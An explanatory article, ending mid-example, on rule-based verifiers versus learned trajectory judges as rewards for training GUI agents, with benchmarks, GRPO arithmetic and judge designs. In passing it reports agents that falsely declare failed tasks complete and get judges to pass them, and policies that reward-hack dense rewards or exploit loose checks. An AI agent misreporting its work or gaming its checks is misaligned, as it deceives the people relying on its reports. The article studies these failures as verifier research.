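# Learned judges and rule-based verifiers as rewards for training GUI agents

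## How GUI agents are rewarded during training

A GUI agent, or computer-use agent, is an AI model that operates ordinary software through its graphical user interface (GUI). It receives screenshots and responds with clicks, keystrokes, scrolling and similar actions. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, something scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

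Office suites and web browsers have no built-in check for whether a task was completed, so training a GUI agent requires a separate way to score its attempts. One option is a rule-based verifier, a program that inspects files, settings, databases or page content after the attempt. Another is a trajectory judge, a vision-language model that reads the record of the attempt and returns a verdict. A third is an interactive verifier, which can also act in the software after the attempt to look for evidence. Researchers disagree about which makes the best training signal.

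### A desktop task and its check

Much of this research relies on *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux in real applications such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the VLC media player. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the experimenter can reset. In one task, a user who has downloaded an episode of a television series to practise listening wants to remove the subtitles from the video and save them as "subtitles.srt" in the same folder.

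Xie and colleagues show a successful run of this task in four actions. The agent first clicked at the top of the media player's window, looking for a menu. It then opened the desktop's search screen, typed "terminal" and pressed Enter. In the terminal, it typed a command to copy the subtitle track into a new file, then another to save a copy of the video without subtitles. Then it declared the task done. The record of such an attempt is called a trajectory, rollout or run. It includes the instruction, the screenshots, the actions and any text the agent wrote.

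The check for this task is in a copy of OSWorld's task files on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. After the agent stops, the system puts a reference copy of the subtitles and a small script into the virtual machine, runs the script, and passes the run only if the script prints "true". The check doesn't use the screenshots or the agent's claim to have finished.

The program checks different evidence for different tasks. When the user asks to delete Amazon's cookies, it fetches Chrome's cookie data and looks for Amazon's domain. When the task is to rename and copy a spreadsheet tab, it compares the saved file with a reference file. An unsent e-mail leaves no finished file to compare, so the program searches the accessibility tree (a structured description of the screen that operating systems provide for assistive tools) for the right addresses in the "To" field, as Xie and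 colleagues show. The benchmark has 134 such checking functions, which return a number between 0 and 1 at the end of the run and so allow partial credit. Thirty of the tasks are impossible by design, and the agent earns its reward on those by saying that they can't be done. According to the user guide to OSWorld, a task writer can also list several acceptable end results and pass a run that matches any of them. The checks themselves contain errors, and XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a revised release in July of that year.

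The usual counterpart for phones is AndroidWorld, which Rawles and colleagues at Google introduced in 2024. It has 116 tasks in 20 Android apps, and details such as names, dates and amounts change each time a task is run. Success is determined by checking the state of the device.

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the true state of a computer from the agent's observation of it. The state includes files, databases, network connections and the memory of each application. The agent gets only an observation, typically a screenshot. OSWorld's checks have access to the state, while a trajectory judge has roughly the observations that the agent had. In the subtitles task, a judge might well see a terminal in which the right command has run and infer that the file exists, but it could not see what the file contains unless the agent had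 opened it.

### What "rule-based reward" refers to

Papers on GUI agents use this phrase for several different things, which makes their results easy to misread.

*ARPO* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a method for training agents on OSWorld tasks, bases the reward on a check of the final state. A run earns 1 if OSWorld's program finds the task complete and 0 otherwise.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, use the phrase for a match against a reference action. Here the trainer takes a run that succeeded, treats the action at each step as the correct answer, and compares the policy's proposal with it. The score is a product of three yes-or-no terms:

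accuracy = (same type of action) × (similar typed text) × (click inside the right box)

If any factor is zero, the whole product is zero. The calculation ignores what the action would do to the computer. If the demonstration had extracted the subtitles through a menu, an agent that opened the terminal instead would score zero at that step, even though the check of the final state would pass both runs. He and colleagues acknowledge that the match can penalise valid alternatives and that it works only where a successful run exists to supply the reference.

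A format check tests only whether software can parse the model's output as an action. Lu and colleagues subtract 1 when the output fails. The rule-based baseline of He and colleagues gives the format check a weight of 0.1 and the match with the reference a weight of 0.9, so a well-formed click on the wrong button still earns 0.1. A trainer can add a format check to any other reward.

The dispute over rules and learned judges is mainly about whether a program that inspects the computer's final state or a model that reads the trajectory should decide success. An experiment in which a judge beats "rule-based reward" may have compared the judge only with reference matching, in which case it doesn't settle this question.

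### Outcome reward and step-level reward

An outcome reward is a single reward for the whole trajectory, such as the reward from OSWorld's checks. It makes credit assignment, or working out which actions led to the result, difficult. In the subtitles run, the later commands didn't use anything from the opening click on the media player, but an outcome reward of 1 credits that click as much as the command that extracted the subtitles. In a failed run, twenty sound actions can be blamed along with one bad one.

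A step-level judgment is a label or score for a single action, and it becomes a process reward when used as a reward in training. To get these judgments, He and colleagues give a vision-language model the instruction, the action history, the proposed next action and the current screenshot with that action's target marked. The model reasons about the action, then labels it correct or incorrect. Because the proposed action never runs, the model has to predict its effect.

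Scoring each action gives the agent feedback at every step and makes failed runs usable as training data, since they may contain many good actions. It also adds a source of error, because an action can look sensible on the screen without helping to complete the task. Hu and colleagues add that overly dense rewards lead to reward hacking, where the agent raises its score without accomplishing the task.

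### GRPO

Both ARPO and PRO-CUA train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to estimate how much reward the policy should expect. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts at the same task with one another. For rollout i, with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the behaviour in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

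Lu and colleagues use groups of eight rollouts. If two of the eight succeed, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Successes get a larger advantage when they are rarer, so a single success in the group would get +2.65. Because every advantage depends on the group's mean and standard deviation, one wrong verdict changes the training signal for all eight rollouts.

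With an outcome reward, the algorithm applies the same Aᵢ to every token (word fragment) that the model produced in rollout i. For each token it computes a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. It then maximises the average of

min( ρAᵢ , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

The clip function holds ρ between the two limits. If the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability increases the objective only until ρ reaches 1 + ε. This limits how far one batch of rollouts can push the policy. Lu and colleagues set the limits at 0.8 and 1.3. Step-level training uses the same calculation, but the group consists of alternative actions for one screen rather than the complete runs used in outcome training.

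The policy learns nothing from a group in which all rewards are equal. If all eight rollouts fail, each reward equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero, and so is the advantage (implementations typically add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero). The same happens if all eight succeed. Such groups are common. If the policy solves a task one time in ten, eight independent attempts all fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

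Lu and colleagues took two steps to give the agent more successful attempts to learn from. They first ran a baseline agent sixteen times on each OSWorld task and kept only the 128 tasks that it solved at least once. They also saved successful trajectories during training, and when every attempt in a group failed, they replaced one with a saved success on the same task. By the end of training, the average reward was 0.75 with these replacements and 0.65 without them.

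The format penalty can also break a tie in rewards. If all eight rollouts fail the task and one also incurs the penalty of −1, the seven parseable failures receive a positive advantage of 0.38, which teaches the policy about syntax but not about the task.

### How model judges entered GUI training

For most websites and phone apps, nobody had written a check of the final state. In April 2024 Pan and colleagues, in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, had general-purpose models judge whether a recorded run had carried out its instruction. They used the verdicts to guide further attempts and to select runs for imitation training. DigiRL, which Bai and colleagues published that June, used a model judge in a reinforcement-learning loop for controlling Android phones. Training began with recorded runs and continued with fresh attempts. DigiRL predates the spread of GRPO to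 GUI agents, and He and colleagues describe its update as imitation of actions with a high estimated advantage. According to Hu and colleagues, it reached a success rate of 67.2% on Android in the Wild, a collection of phone tasks.

WebRL, by Qi and colleagues (November 2024), trained a reward model for web tasks and generated new practice tasks from those the agent had failed. ZeroGUI, by Yang and colleagues (May 2025), automated more of the process by having a vision-language model both propose the tasks and judge the attempts, so training needed no hand-written checks. To avoid passing failed runs, ZeroGUI queried its judge several times and required the answers to agree. PRO-CUA (2026) also uses a judge, but to assess individual actions.

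### Measuring a verifier's mistakes

Any verifier can pass a run that failed (a false accept) or fail a run that succeeded (a false reject). To count these errors, researchers need runs whose true outcomes they know, usually from human labels. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Verifier passes the run | Verifier fails the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run truly succeeded | 32 | 8 (false rejects) | 40 |
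| Run truly failed | 12 (false accepts) | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

Precision is the share of passed runs that truly succeeded, here 32 of 44, or 73%. During training, this is the share of positive rewards that are correct. Recall is the share of true successes that the verifier passed, here 32 of 40, or 80%. The false-accept rate is the share of true failures that it passed, here 12 of 60, or 20%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 76%. It stays low if either of the two is low, so a judge cannot get a high F1 by passing nearly everything when most runs are failures. But F1 weights precision and recall equally, so a judge with many false accepts can have the same F1 as one with many false rejects.

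A judge's precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the same judge, with a recall of 80% and a false-accept rate of 20%, scores a weaker agent that succeeds in only 10 of 100 runs. It passes 8 of the 10 successes and 18 of the 90 failures. Its precision falls to 31%, so more than two thirds of the positive rewards go to failed runs.

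## The case for rule-based verifiers

The simplest argument for a rule-based verifier is consistency. A program that inspects the final state of a computer returns the same verdict whenever it gets the same state. This matters for GRPO because if two attempts at a task leave identical files behind and a model judge passes only one of them, training pushes the policy towards that attempt and away from the other for no good reason.

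A developer can also read the program to see exactly what it requires, and test it. Hu and colleagues give this as the practical reason rules remain useful for training strong models. They argue that a policy can learn to exploit a model judge's subjective assessments, whereas a rule ties the reward to observable changes in the interface.

A program can inspect things that a screenshot doesn't show. Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet total that updates when the figures change. A cell displaying 550 may hold a formula or a number that the agent typed in. The two can look the same on the screen, but a program can open the file and check which one the cell contains.

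Rules are also cheap to run, because a typical check makes no model calls. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents for 1,000 steps, with 128 tasks per step and 16 attempts at each task. That comes to about two million verdicts, so even a small charge per verdict adds up.

Finally, an agent can't get a failed run past a rule-based verifier just by claiming success. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the user wanted a search filter containing a particular ID. The agent failed several times and then wrote that it had succeeded. A judge built on GPT-4o repeated the claim and passed the run, although the agent had applied no filter. In another run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge agreed.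 A program that checked the active filters or the address of the open page would have ignored these claims.

Hu and colleagues qualify their defence of rules, calling them task-specific approximations that are incomplete and can be gamed. Their defence is only partly about checks of the final state, because many of their examples score single actions against annotated targets.

### Generating tasks and their checkers

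Rules take little compute to run but a lot of work to write. Each training task needs an instruction, a starting state and a program to score the result, and Wang and colleagues estimate that writing all three by hand takes an expert hours. A learned judge can score any task that someone can describe, so critics of rules say that only judges can cover enough software. CUA-Gym is an attempt to address this objection by having coding agents write all three parts.

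The process starts from an instruction and a list of the files and application states that the task requires. A coordinating agent sets up two virtual machines. An agent called the Generator builds the starting state on one machine and the "golden" state that a successful attempt should leave behind on the other. A second agent, the Discriminator, writes the scoring program. It can inspect the state of both machines but can't see the Generator's scripts. Wang and colleagues separated building the golden state from writing the scoring program because an agent that does both tends to check for traces of its own construction steps instead of testing whether the task is complete.

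The scoring program divides the task into parts and gives partial credit. In a sample check for a mock team-chat site, the program adds 0.25 if the first channel's new name is "engineering" and another 0.25 if the content of the first message in that channel has changed.

The system accepts a task only if it meets five conditions:

- the script for the starting state runs without errors;
- the script for the golden state runs without errors;
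- the scoring program gives the golden state exactly 1;
- it gives the starting state exactly 0;
- it contains none of a list of forbidden shortcuts, such as returning a fixed score or giving credit because a file exists without examining its contents.

The agents have five rounds to meet these conditions, after which the system rejects the task.

These conditions test the scoring program on just two states. A program could meet them and still reject a second valid way of finishing the task, or accept a near miss. Two later filters check for such faults. First, language models from several developers review and vote on each task. Then Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts the task, and both the scoring program and a vision-language judge score each attempt. If their average scores differ by more than a set amount, the system returns the program to the Discriminator for revision. CUA-Gym therefore also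 relies on a model judge, but uses it to test the scoring program before training begins, not to score every attempt during training.

The vote removed about 3,100 tasks and the trial attempts another 1,278, together about 12% of the tasks that reached the filters. The final dataset has 32,112 tasks in 110 environments: 16 desktop applications and 94 mock websites, which coding agents also built. Real websites have logins, rate limits and changing content, which prevent a trainer from resetting them to a known state. Each mock site can report what has changed since the attempt began, so the scoring program doesn't have to extract this from the page.

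Wang and colleagues trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family on 10,858 of the tasks. They first trained the models to imitate 3,578 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then applied reinforcement learning with GSPO, which is similar to GRPO but computes the ratio ρ for a whole sequence instead of for each token. On OSWorld-Verified, the smaller model rose from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger from 62.2% to 72.6%. On WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites that the training didn't include, the smaller model rose from 40.8% to 44.5% and the larger from 54.0% to 56.0%.

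After the imitation stage alone, the smaller model scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, slightly below its starting point, so imitation doesn't explain its gain. The amount of data also mattered. In runs with about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, the largest set produced the highest peak, and its curve showed no sign of levelling off.

These results show that generated rules can train a strong agent, but not that a judge would have trained a worse one, because Wang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on a judge's verdicts. They also ran each of their largest experiments only once. And both benchmarks score agents with rules, so part of the gain could come from learning what rule-based verifiers accept.

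Other groups have taken the same approach. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced more than 24,000 checkable tasks and nearly 3,000 tasks that its developers consider high-quality for reinforcement learning. Their agent reached 68.7% on OSWorld. *RecreationWorld* (2026) groups both projects with Qwen-CUA, which also trains on long tasks with programmatic checks.

The objection that rules can't scale is therefore now much weaker for office software and websites that a developer can copy. It still holds for live services. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their mock sites leave out login procedures, connections to other companies' services, network delays and rare server failures.

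### Rules against human labels

Lù and colleagues tested how often the rules of existing benchmarks agree with human judgments. They collected 1,302 trajectories on five web-task benchmarks from agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Six experts labelled the trajectories for success, unwanted side effects and repetitive behaviour. When a second expert labelled one agent's WebArena trajectories, the two sets of success labels matched 89.3% of the time.

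The researchers held back 1,106 of the runs as a test set and used it to compare the benchmarks' own rules with twelve judges. Nine of these used a new, simple design in which the judge receives the agent's actions and reasoning together with the final page, as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree. Two followed the method Pan and colleagues published in 2024, and the last, NNetNav, reads a summary of how the page changed during the run.

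| Verifier | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8 | 55.9 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o, tree | 69.8 | 83.1 | 75.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tree | 68.8 | 81.6 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.3, tree | 67.7 | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, tree | 64.3 | 89.8 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, tree | 61.5 | 86.1 | 71.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4 | 76.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o, screenshot | 68.1 | 80.3 | 73.7 |
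| Qwen2.5-VL, screenshot | 64.5 | 86.1 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, screenshot | 64.5 | 78.3 | 70.8 |
| Pan and colleagues' method, caption of final screen | 67.7 | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| Pan and colleagues' method, screenshot | 67.6 | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| NNetNav | 52.5 | 82.4 | 64.1 |

According to the experts, about 16 of every 100 runs that the rules passed had failed, compared with 30 of every 100 that the most precise learned judge passed. But the rules also rejected 44 of every 100 successful runs, while the same judge rejected 17.

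Lù and colleagues emphasise the successes that rule-based verifiers miss, but they use precision as their main measure because rewarding failed attempts trains an agent to repeat them. In their results, rules have higher precision than learned judges, which favours rules for training.

The rules' advantage in precision didn't hold on every benchmark. Their precision was 100% on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in workplace software, and between 79% and 85% on WebArena, VisualWebArena and the harder WorkArena++. On AssistantBench, where agents search the live web, it was only 25%, against 87.5% for the judge that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the accessibility tree. AssistantBench contributed only 33 tasks, so its result is less certain.

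Low recall can distort comparisons between agents. On WebArena, the experts put the success rate of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent at 55.1%, while the rules gave 30.8% and a GPT-4o judge 64.1%. The experts also found a higher success rate for the GPT-4o agent than for the Qwen2.5-VL agent (42.3% against 33.3%), but the rules gave it a lower one (25.6% against 29.5%).

One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, which failed because the rule accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park". In reinforcement learning, an agent that sometimes gave the bare name would earn a reward for doing so and would probably learn to answer that way. The recall of 55.9% comes from agents without such training, so these rules may miss fewer successes later in a training run than that figure suggests.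 But where a rule rejects a different and equally good result, training would steer the agent away from valid solutions.

The judges in the table date from early 2025. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several newer ones on the same benchmark, and none matches the rules' precision. WebJudge, running on OpenAI's o4-mini, comes closest at 82.0%, but its recall is 47.8%. CUAJudge, on GPT-5-mini, has 75.2% precision and 53.6% recall. The paper's own judge, SeekJudge-9B, has 74.2% precision and 79.2% recall, and its F1 is 9.5 points above the rules'.

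### A blind re-check of 71 disagreements

Wan and colleagues also looked for errors in rules by comparing them with a strong judge based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They ran the judge on about 1,000 trajectories from OmniGUIRewardBench, whose success labels come from rules. The judge and the rules disagreed on 71 trajectories. A person reviewed those 71 without knowing which verdict came from which source, and agreed with the judge on 48 and with the rules on 23.

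If the reviewer was always right, the rules made at least 48 mistakes in about 1,000 runs, or roughly 5%, and the judge made at least 23. Nobody re-checked the runs on which the two agreed, so neither count includes any mistakes they shared. Wan and colleagues were also proposing their own judge, which is some reason to want an independent repetition, although the blind review reduces the scope for bias.

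The study gives good reason to doubt that rules are ground truth, but less reason to replace them in training. The rules and the judge agreed on about 93% of the runs, and Wan and colleagues found that Codex cost about a hundred times as much per case as cheaper judges. A developer who needs two million verdicts would have to use a much cheaper judge, which might not compare as well with the rules.

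### How rules go wrong

Wan and colleagues attribute the errors of rules to three causes, though they argue from examples and don't measure how common each one is.

The first objection is that a task can have more valid outcomes than its rule allows. Lù and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a Google Pixel phone on a classifieds site and make an offer. If the rule accepts only one listing, an agent that finds another suitable phone will fail. Task writers can add alternatives, as OSWorld permits, but only the ones they think of. For an instruction such as "draw a picture", no list could be complete. Wan and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of agent benchmarks by Zhu, Jin and colleagues to support this objection.

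Software updates cause a second kind of error. Many rules depend on an application's page layout or internal interfaces. When a new version changes either, the parser, which is the code that extracts the relevant information, stops working. Parsers are easy to get wrong even without an update. In its notes for coding agents, CUA-Gym warns that a spreadsheet library may return no colour value for a cell that uses a theme colour, and that the library's names for chart types differ from those in LibreOffice's menus. A check that overlooked either point could mark correct work as wrong.

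The third cause is an outdated reference answer. If the task is to name a company's chief executive and the company later appoints someone new, the rule will reject the correct name and accept the old one.

Developers can avoid much of the trouble that software updates and outdated answers cause for rule-based verifiers by freezing the environment. A virtual machine can restore the same version of an application before every attempt, and a mock website changes only when its developer changes it. However, the agent then trains on software that gradually falls behind what people use, and developers must repair the checks whenever they update that software.

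All three causes can make a rule reject good work, but a rule can also pass a run in which the agent hasn't done the task. Wang and colleagues mention a chart with the right values but no axis labels. If the user asked for labels and the program compares only the values, the run passes. For a similar reason, they ban checks that test only whether a file exists. In the subtitles task, such a check would accept an empty file called "subtitles.srt". The sample check for the team-chat site, as printed, has a related weakness because it gives credit for any change to the message.

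Even a correct check may reward an agent that did nothing useful. An agent that declared every OSWorld task impossible, without opening any application, would earn the reward on the impossible ones, which are 8% of the benchmark.

A check of the final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their programs give the same score to a clean edit and to a destructive series of actions that happens to produce the same result. The difference might matter a great deal to a user on a real computer.

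### Repairing a faulty rule

Defenders reply that people can find a faulty rule and repair it once for everyone. Wan and colleagues note that the developers of OSWorld corrected its checks after users reported errors, which led to the OSWorld-Verified release. If a program rejects a correct answer written as a full sentence because it demands an exact phrase, a developer can change that line, confirm that the program now accepts the answer and still rejects wrong ones, and publish the new version. The correction affects only that task, whereas rewriting a judge's prompt to fix one mistake may change its verdicts on thousands of other tasks.

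This reply is strongest for a small benchmark such as OSWorld, whose many users examine surprising results. Even there, users are probably more likely to notice when a verifier rejects correct work than when it accepts failed work, because researchers have more reason to investigate a point their agent wrongly lost.

Faulty checks are harder to catch when the rules are generated. CUA-Gym has 87 times as many tasks as OSWorld, and its developers use language models and trial runs to find faults that nobody has time to look for. They expect some loose checks to remain. They are releasing the dataset openly, so other researchers can correct those checks, but a policy may learn to exploit one long before anyone reads it.

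## The case for learned trajectory judges

The main argument for a learned judge is that it can score many kinds of tasks. It needs only the instruction and a record of the attempt, so the same judge can score attempts in a phone app, on a shopping site or in a desktop program. It can also score open-ended tasks that a rule can't check.

Learned judges matter most on live websites. In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a phone agent on instructions such as "Go to newegg.com, search for razer kraken, and select the first entry". A single judge, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro prompted with a few human-labelled runs, scored every task with an average error of 2.8% against human judgment. The researchers also froze one copy of the agent and let another continue learning from fresh attempts several days later. The frozen copy's success rate gradually fell as the websites changed, while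 the other copy's held up.

Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroGUI*, add that judging is easier than writing a rule, because a judge only has to assess the result the agent reached. They had GPT-4o generate more than 4,000 desktop tasks and trained on 725 of them.

A judge can also score old recordings, because it can use the saved screenshots. A check of the final state no longer works once the trainer has reset the machine. Wan and colleagues applied their judge to recordings, many from public collections, of 10,905 tasks in 1,473 applications. By comparison, CUA-Gym's generated rules cover 110 environments. In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a judge to filter 15,110 recorded attempts by phone agents. Two agents trained to imitate the attempts it passed gained 6.9 and 5.0 points on AndroidWorld, while imitating the unfiltered collection made both agents worse.

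The same judge can also be useful after training, since people don't write a program to check each of their requests. Li and colleagues let a judge decide after each attempt whether the agent should try again, up to three attempts in total. This raised the two agents' AndroidWorld scores by 8.6 and 5.8 points.

These arguments show where a trainer can use a judge, but not how often the judge is right. Evidence on accuracy is scarcest for open-ended tasks, where judges have the clearest advantage. Some collections of test runs use rules to label success, so they contain only tasks that a rule can check.

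### Finding the decisive evidence

A long run may contain dozens of screenshots, and the outcome can depend on one small detail in one of them. Judge designs differ mostly in how they try to find that detail.

Reading only the last few screenshots takes the least compute. This works when the final screen shows the result, but some tasks require a comparison with an earlier screen. If a user asks an agent to delete the older of two files, a screenshot of the remaining file may not show whether the agent deleted the right one.

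The ZeroGUI judge takes every screenshot as input. It is prompted to describe what success would look like, go through the screenshots in order, and then decide whether the task is complete in the last one. A task that the agent completed and later undid counts as a failure. Yang and colleagues tested this design on runs they had labelled by hand. With only the final screenshot, the judge had a precision of 47.5% and a recall of 40.4%. With all the screenshots, precision rose to 53.7% and recall to 61.7%.

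They also tried adding the agent's own text. Recall rose to 74.5%, but precision fell to 44.3% because the agent's false claims of success led the judge to pass failed runs. They therefore left the text out. Finally, they queried the judge four times and passed a run only if all four answers agreed. Precision rose to 61.5% and recall fell to 51.1%. Those figures imply that voting removed about 40% of the false accepts and 17% of the correct ones. The remaining false accepts passed all four queries, so the judge was often repeating the same mistake.

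DigiRL's judge instead checks whether the current state shows a completed task. Li and colleagues describe it as checking each state in turn and stopping at the first one that satisfies the goal. Each decision is simple, but one mistaken acceptance is enough to pass a failed run. If a judge wrongly accepted 3% of unfinished screens and its mistakes were independent, it would pass about 46% of failed 20-screen runs (1 − 0.97²⁰).

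Li and colleagues tested this procedure on OmniGUIRewardBench, their collection of 1,409 runs on Ubuntu, Windows, macOS, Android and the web. About half the runs were successes under the rules of their original benchmarks. On the Android runs, a state-by-state judge built on Qwen3-VL-8B had 96.9% recall but only 63.3% precision, as one would expect if mistaken acceptances accumulate. The low error rate in DigiRL is probably due partly to its tasks, which are mostly searches and shopping requests whose results are visible on one screen.

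A third approach, which Xue and colleagues used in WebJudge (2025) and CUAJudge (2026), is to select the important screenshots before judging. In the version of CUAJudge that Wan and colleagues ran, a small open model picks out key images and GPT-5-mini then judges the run. This reduces irrelevant material, but the judge still has to find the decisive detail among several images at once. For a run with 52 images, CUAJudge's largest request contained about 80,000 tokens.

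### OS-Themis and milestones

OS-Themis divides the work among four separately prompted models: a Selector, a Verifier, a Reviewer and a Judge. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a run in Markor, a note-taking app for Android. The user wanted "Hello, World!" at the top of a note. The agent typed "Hello, world!", with a lowercase "w", and declared the task complete without saving the file.

The Selector reads the instruction and the agent's log, then picks out milestones, the steps the task can't succeed without. For each one, it writes what the screen should show afterwards and why that matters. In the Markor run, it chose opening the app, opening the note, placing the cursor at the top and inserting the text. But it described the last milestone as the appearance of "Hello, world!", which repeated the agent's mistake.

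The Verifier checks each milestone by comparing the screenshots from before and after that step. It marked all four as achieved and even described the capitalisation as proper. When Li and colleagues asked for a verdict at this point, the system passed the run.

Next, the Reviewer looks for missing milestones, lax criteria and weak evidence. It may raise only objections that the record supports. Here it raised the small "w", the unsaved file and the position of the cursor. The Selector and Verifier checked these points and returned the results. The system allows at most two rounds of review.

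Finally, the Judge takes the instruction, the run and the whole exchange among the other three as input, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. It gave the Markor run a 0.

The Selector chose about seven milestones per run on OmniGUIRewardBench, where runs averaged about 20 steps. Li and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler designs that used the same underlying models.

| Model | Design | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
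|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | State by state | 62.2 | 72.1 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Last two screenshots | 86.3 | 60.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | OS-Themis | 86.3 | 69.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | State by state | 66.6 | 69.0 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Last two screenshots | 85.5 | 70.9 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | OS-Themis | 92.8 | 82.3 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5 | State by state | 89.3 | 9.6 | 17.3 |
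| GPT-5 | Last two screenshots | 89.7 | 59.9 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5 | OS-Themis | 93.4 | 70.6 | 80.4 |

OS-Themis has the highest F1 with all three models, and its lead over the last-two-screenshots design is larger with Qwen3-VL-235B than with the smaller Qwen model. Li and colleagues label that simpler design "ZeroGUI", but the original ZeroGUI judge, as Yang and colleagues describe it, reads every screenshot and takes a vote. The table therefore doesn't show that OS-Themis would beat the original judge.

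To find out what each part contributes, Li and colleagues removed or altered one at a time, with Qwen3-VL-235B in every role.

| Version of OS-Themis | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.0 | 92.8 | 82.3 |
| No Selector: the Verifier checks every step | 83.3 | 79.7 | 88.9 |
| No Verifier: every milestone counts as achieved | 81.9 | 77.2 | 90.1 |
| No Reviewer | 86.9 | 85.7 | 88.4 |
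| Reviewer gives advice instead of looking for faults | 87.8 | 88.7 | 86.4 |
| Selector doesn't write down what the Verifier should look for | 86.9 | 84.6 | 90.0 |
| No Judge: a run passes only if every milestone does | 52.5 | 89.7 | 5.0 |

Removing the Selector gives the Verifier more evidence but makes the system's verdicts worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to evidence dilution, in which many trivial successes hide the one failure that matters.

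The Reviewer has a small effect on accuracy because it mostly replaces false accepts with false rejects. The percentages imply that, over the 1,409 runs, it prevented about 60 false accepts and caused about 40 false rejects. Li and colleagues chose the fault-finding version because they consider false accepts more harmful in training.

The last row shows why a judge can't require every milestone to pass: under that rule, the system recognised only 5% of successful runs. Li and colleagues explain that agents often make a mistake on the way and still complete the task, but occasional mistakes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If each successful run had seven milestones, and each milestone passed independently 90% of the time, 48% of those runs would still pass. The much lower recall suggests that the Verifier was failing a large share of milestones in successful runs, either because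 the agent had recovered from many errors or because the criteria were too strict. The final Judge has to determine which of those failures affected the result.

In another test, Li and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-8B in all four roles and upgraded one role at a time to the 235B model. Upgrading the Verifier raised accuracy from 79.4% to 82.5%, and upgrading the Judge raised it to 82.4%. Upgrading the Selector raised it only to 80.6%, while upgrading the Reviewer improved precision but barely changed accuracy. A developer who can run only one large model would therefore gain the most accuracy by using it as the Verifier, which reads the screens, or the Judge, which makes the final decision.

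All this checking takes a lot of computation and time. On average, OS-Themis makes 14 model calls, reads about 165,000 tokens and takes 118 seconds to judge a run. The delay matters less than the computation, because the system can judge finished runs while others continue, and Li and colleagues took about 3,420 seconds to collect a batch of attempts.

OS-Themis also depends on the agent's written reasoning, which the Selector uses to choose milestones. On AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues' set of human-labelled web runs, OS-Themis had a precision of 76.1% but a recall of only 54.4%, even with the 235B model. Li and colleagues note that many of the successful runs in the benchmark record actions without reasoning. They also blame the shortage of successful runs, but that can't explain the low recall, because recall is calculated only over successful runs.

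### SeekJudge and its questions

Wan and colleagues divide judging into finding the screenshot with the decisive evidence and identifying the relevant detail in it correctly. SeekJudge uses a separate component for each task so that no model has to process more than two images at a time.

Two components, Condense and Ground, first turn the run into a text timeline. For each step, Condense compares the screenshots from before and after the action and describes the change in a few lines. Ground takes the raw action, such as a click at coordinates (128, 453), and identifies the button or field at that point.

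A third component, Seek, reads the timeline. If the text isn't enough to reach a conclusion, Seek chooses one screenshot and writes a question about it. The fourth component, Analyze, receives only that question and screenshot, and answers in text. Seek adds the answer to its notes, then either asks another question or reaches a conclusion. The process is limited to eight rounds.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to add a total below a column of expenses and wants the total to update when the figures change. The expenses are in cells B2 to B11, but the agent types =SUM(B2:B10) into cell B12 and declares the task complete.

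1. For the typing step, Condense writes that B12 was empty and now displays 550. Ground writes that the agent entered =SUM(B2:B10) in that cell.
2. From the timeline, Seek can tell that B12 contains a formula, so the total will update. The timeline doesn't give the last row of expenses.
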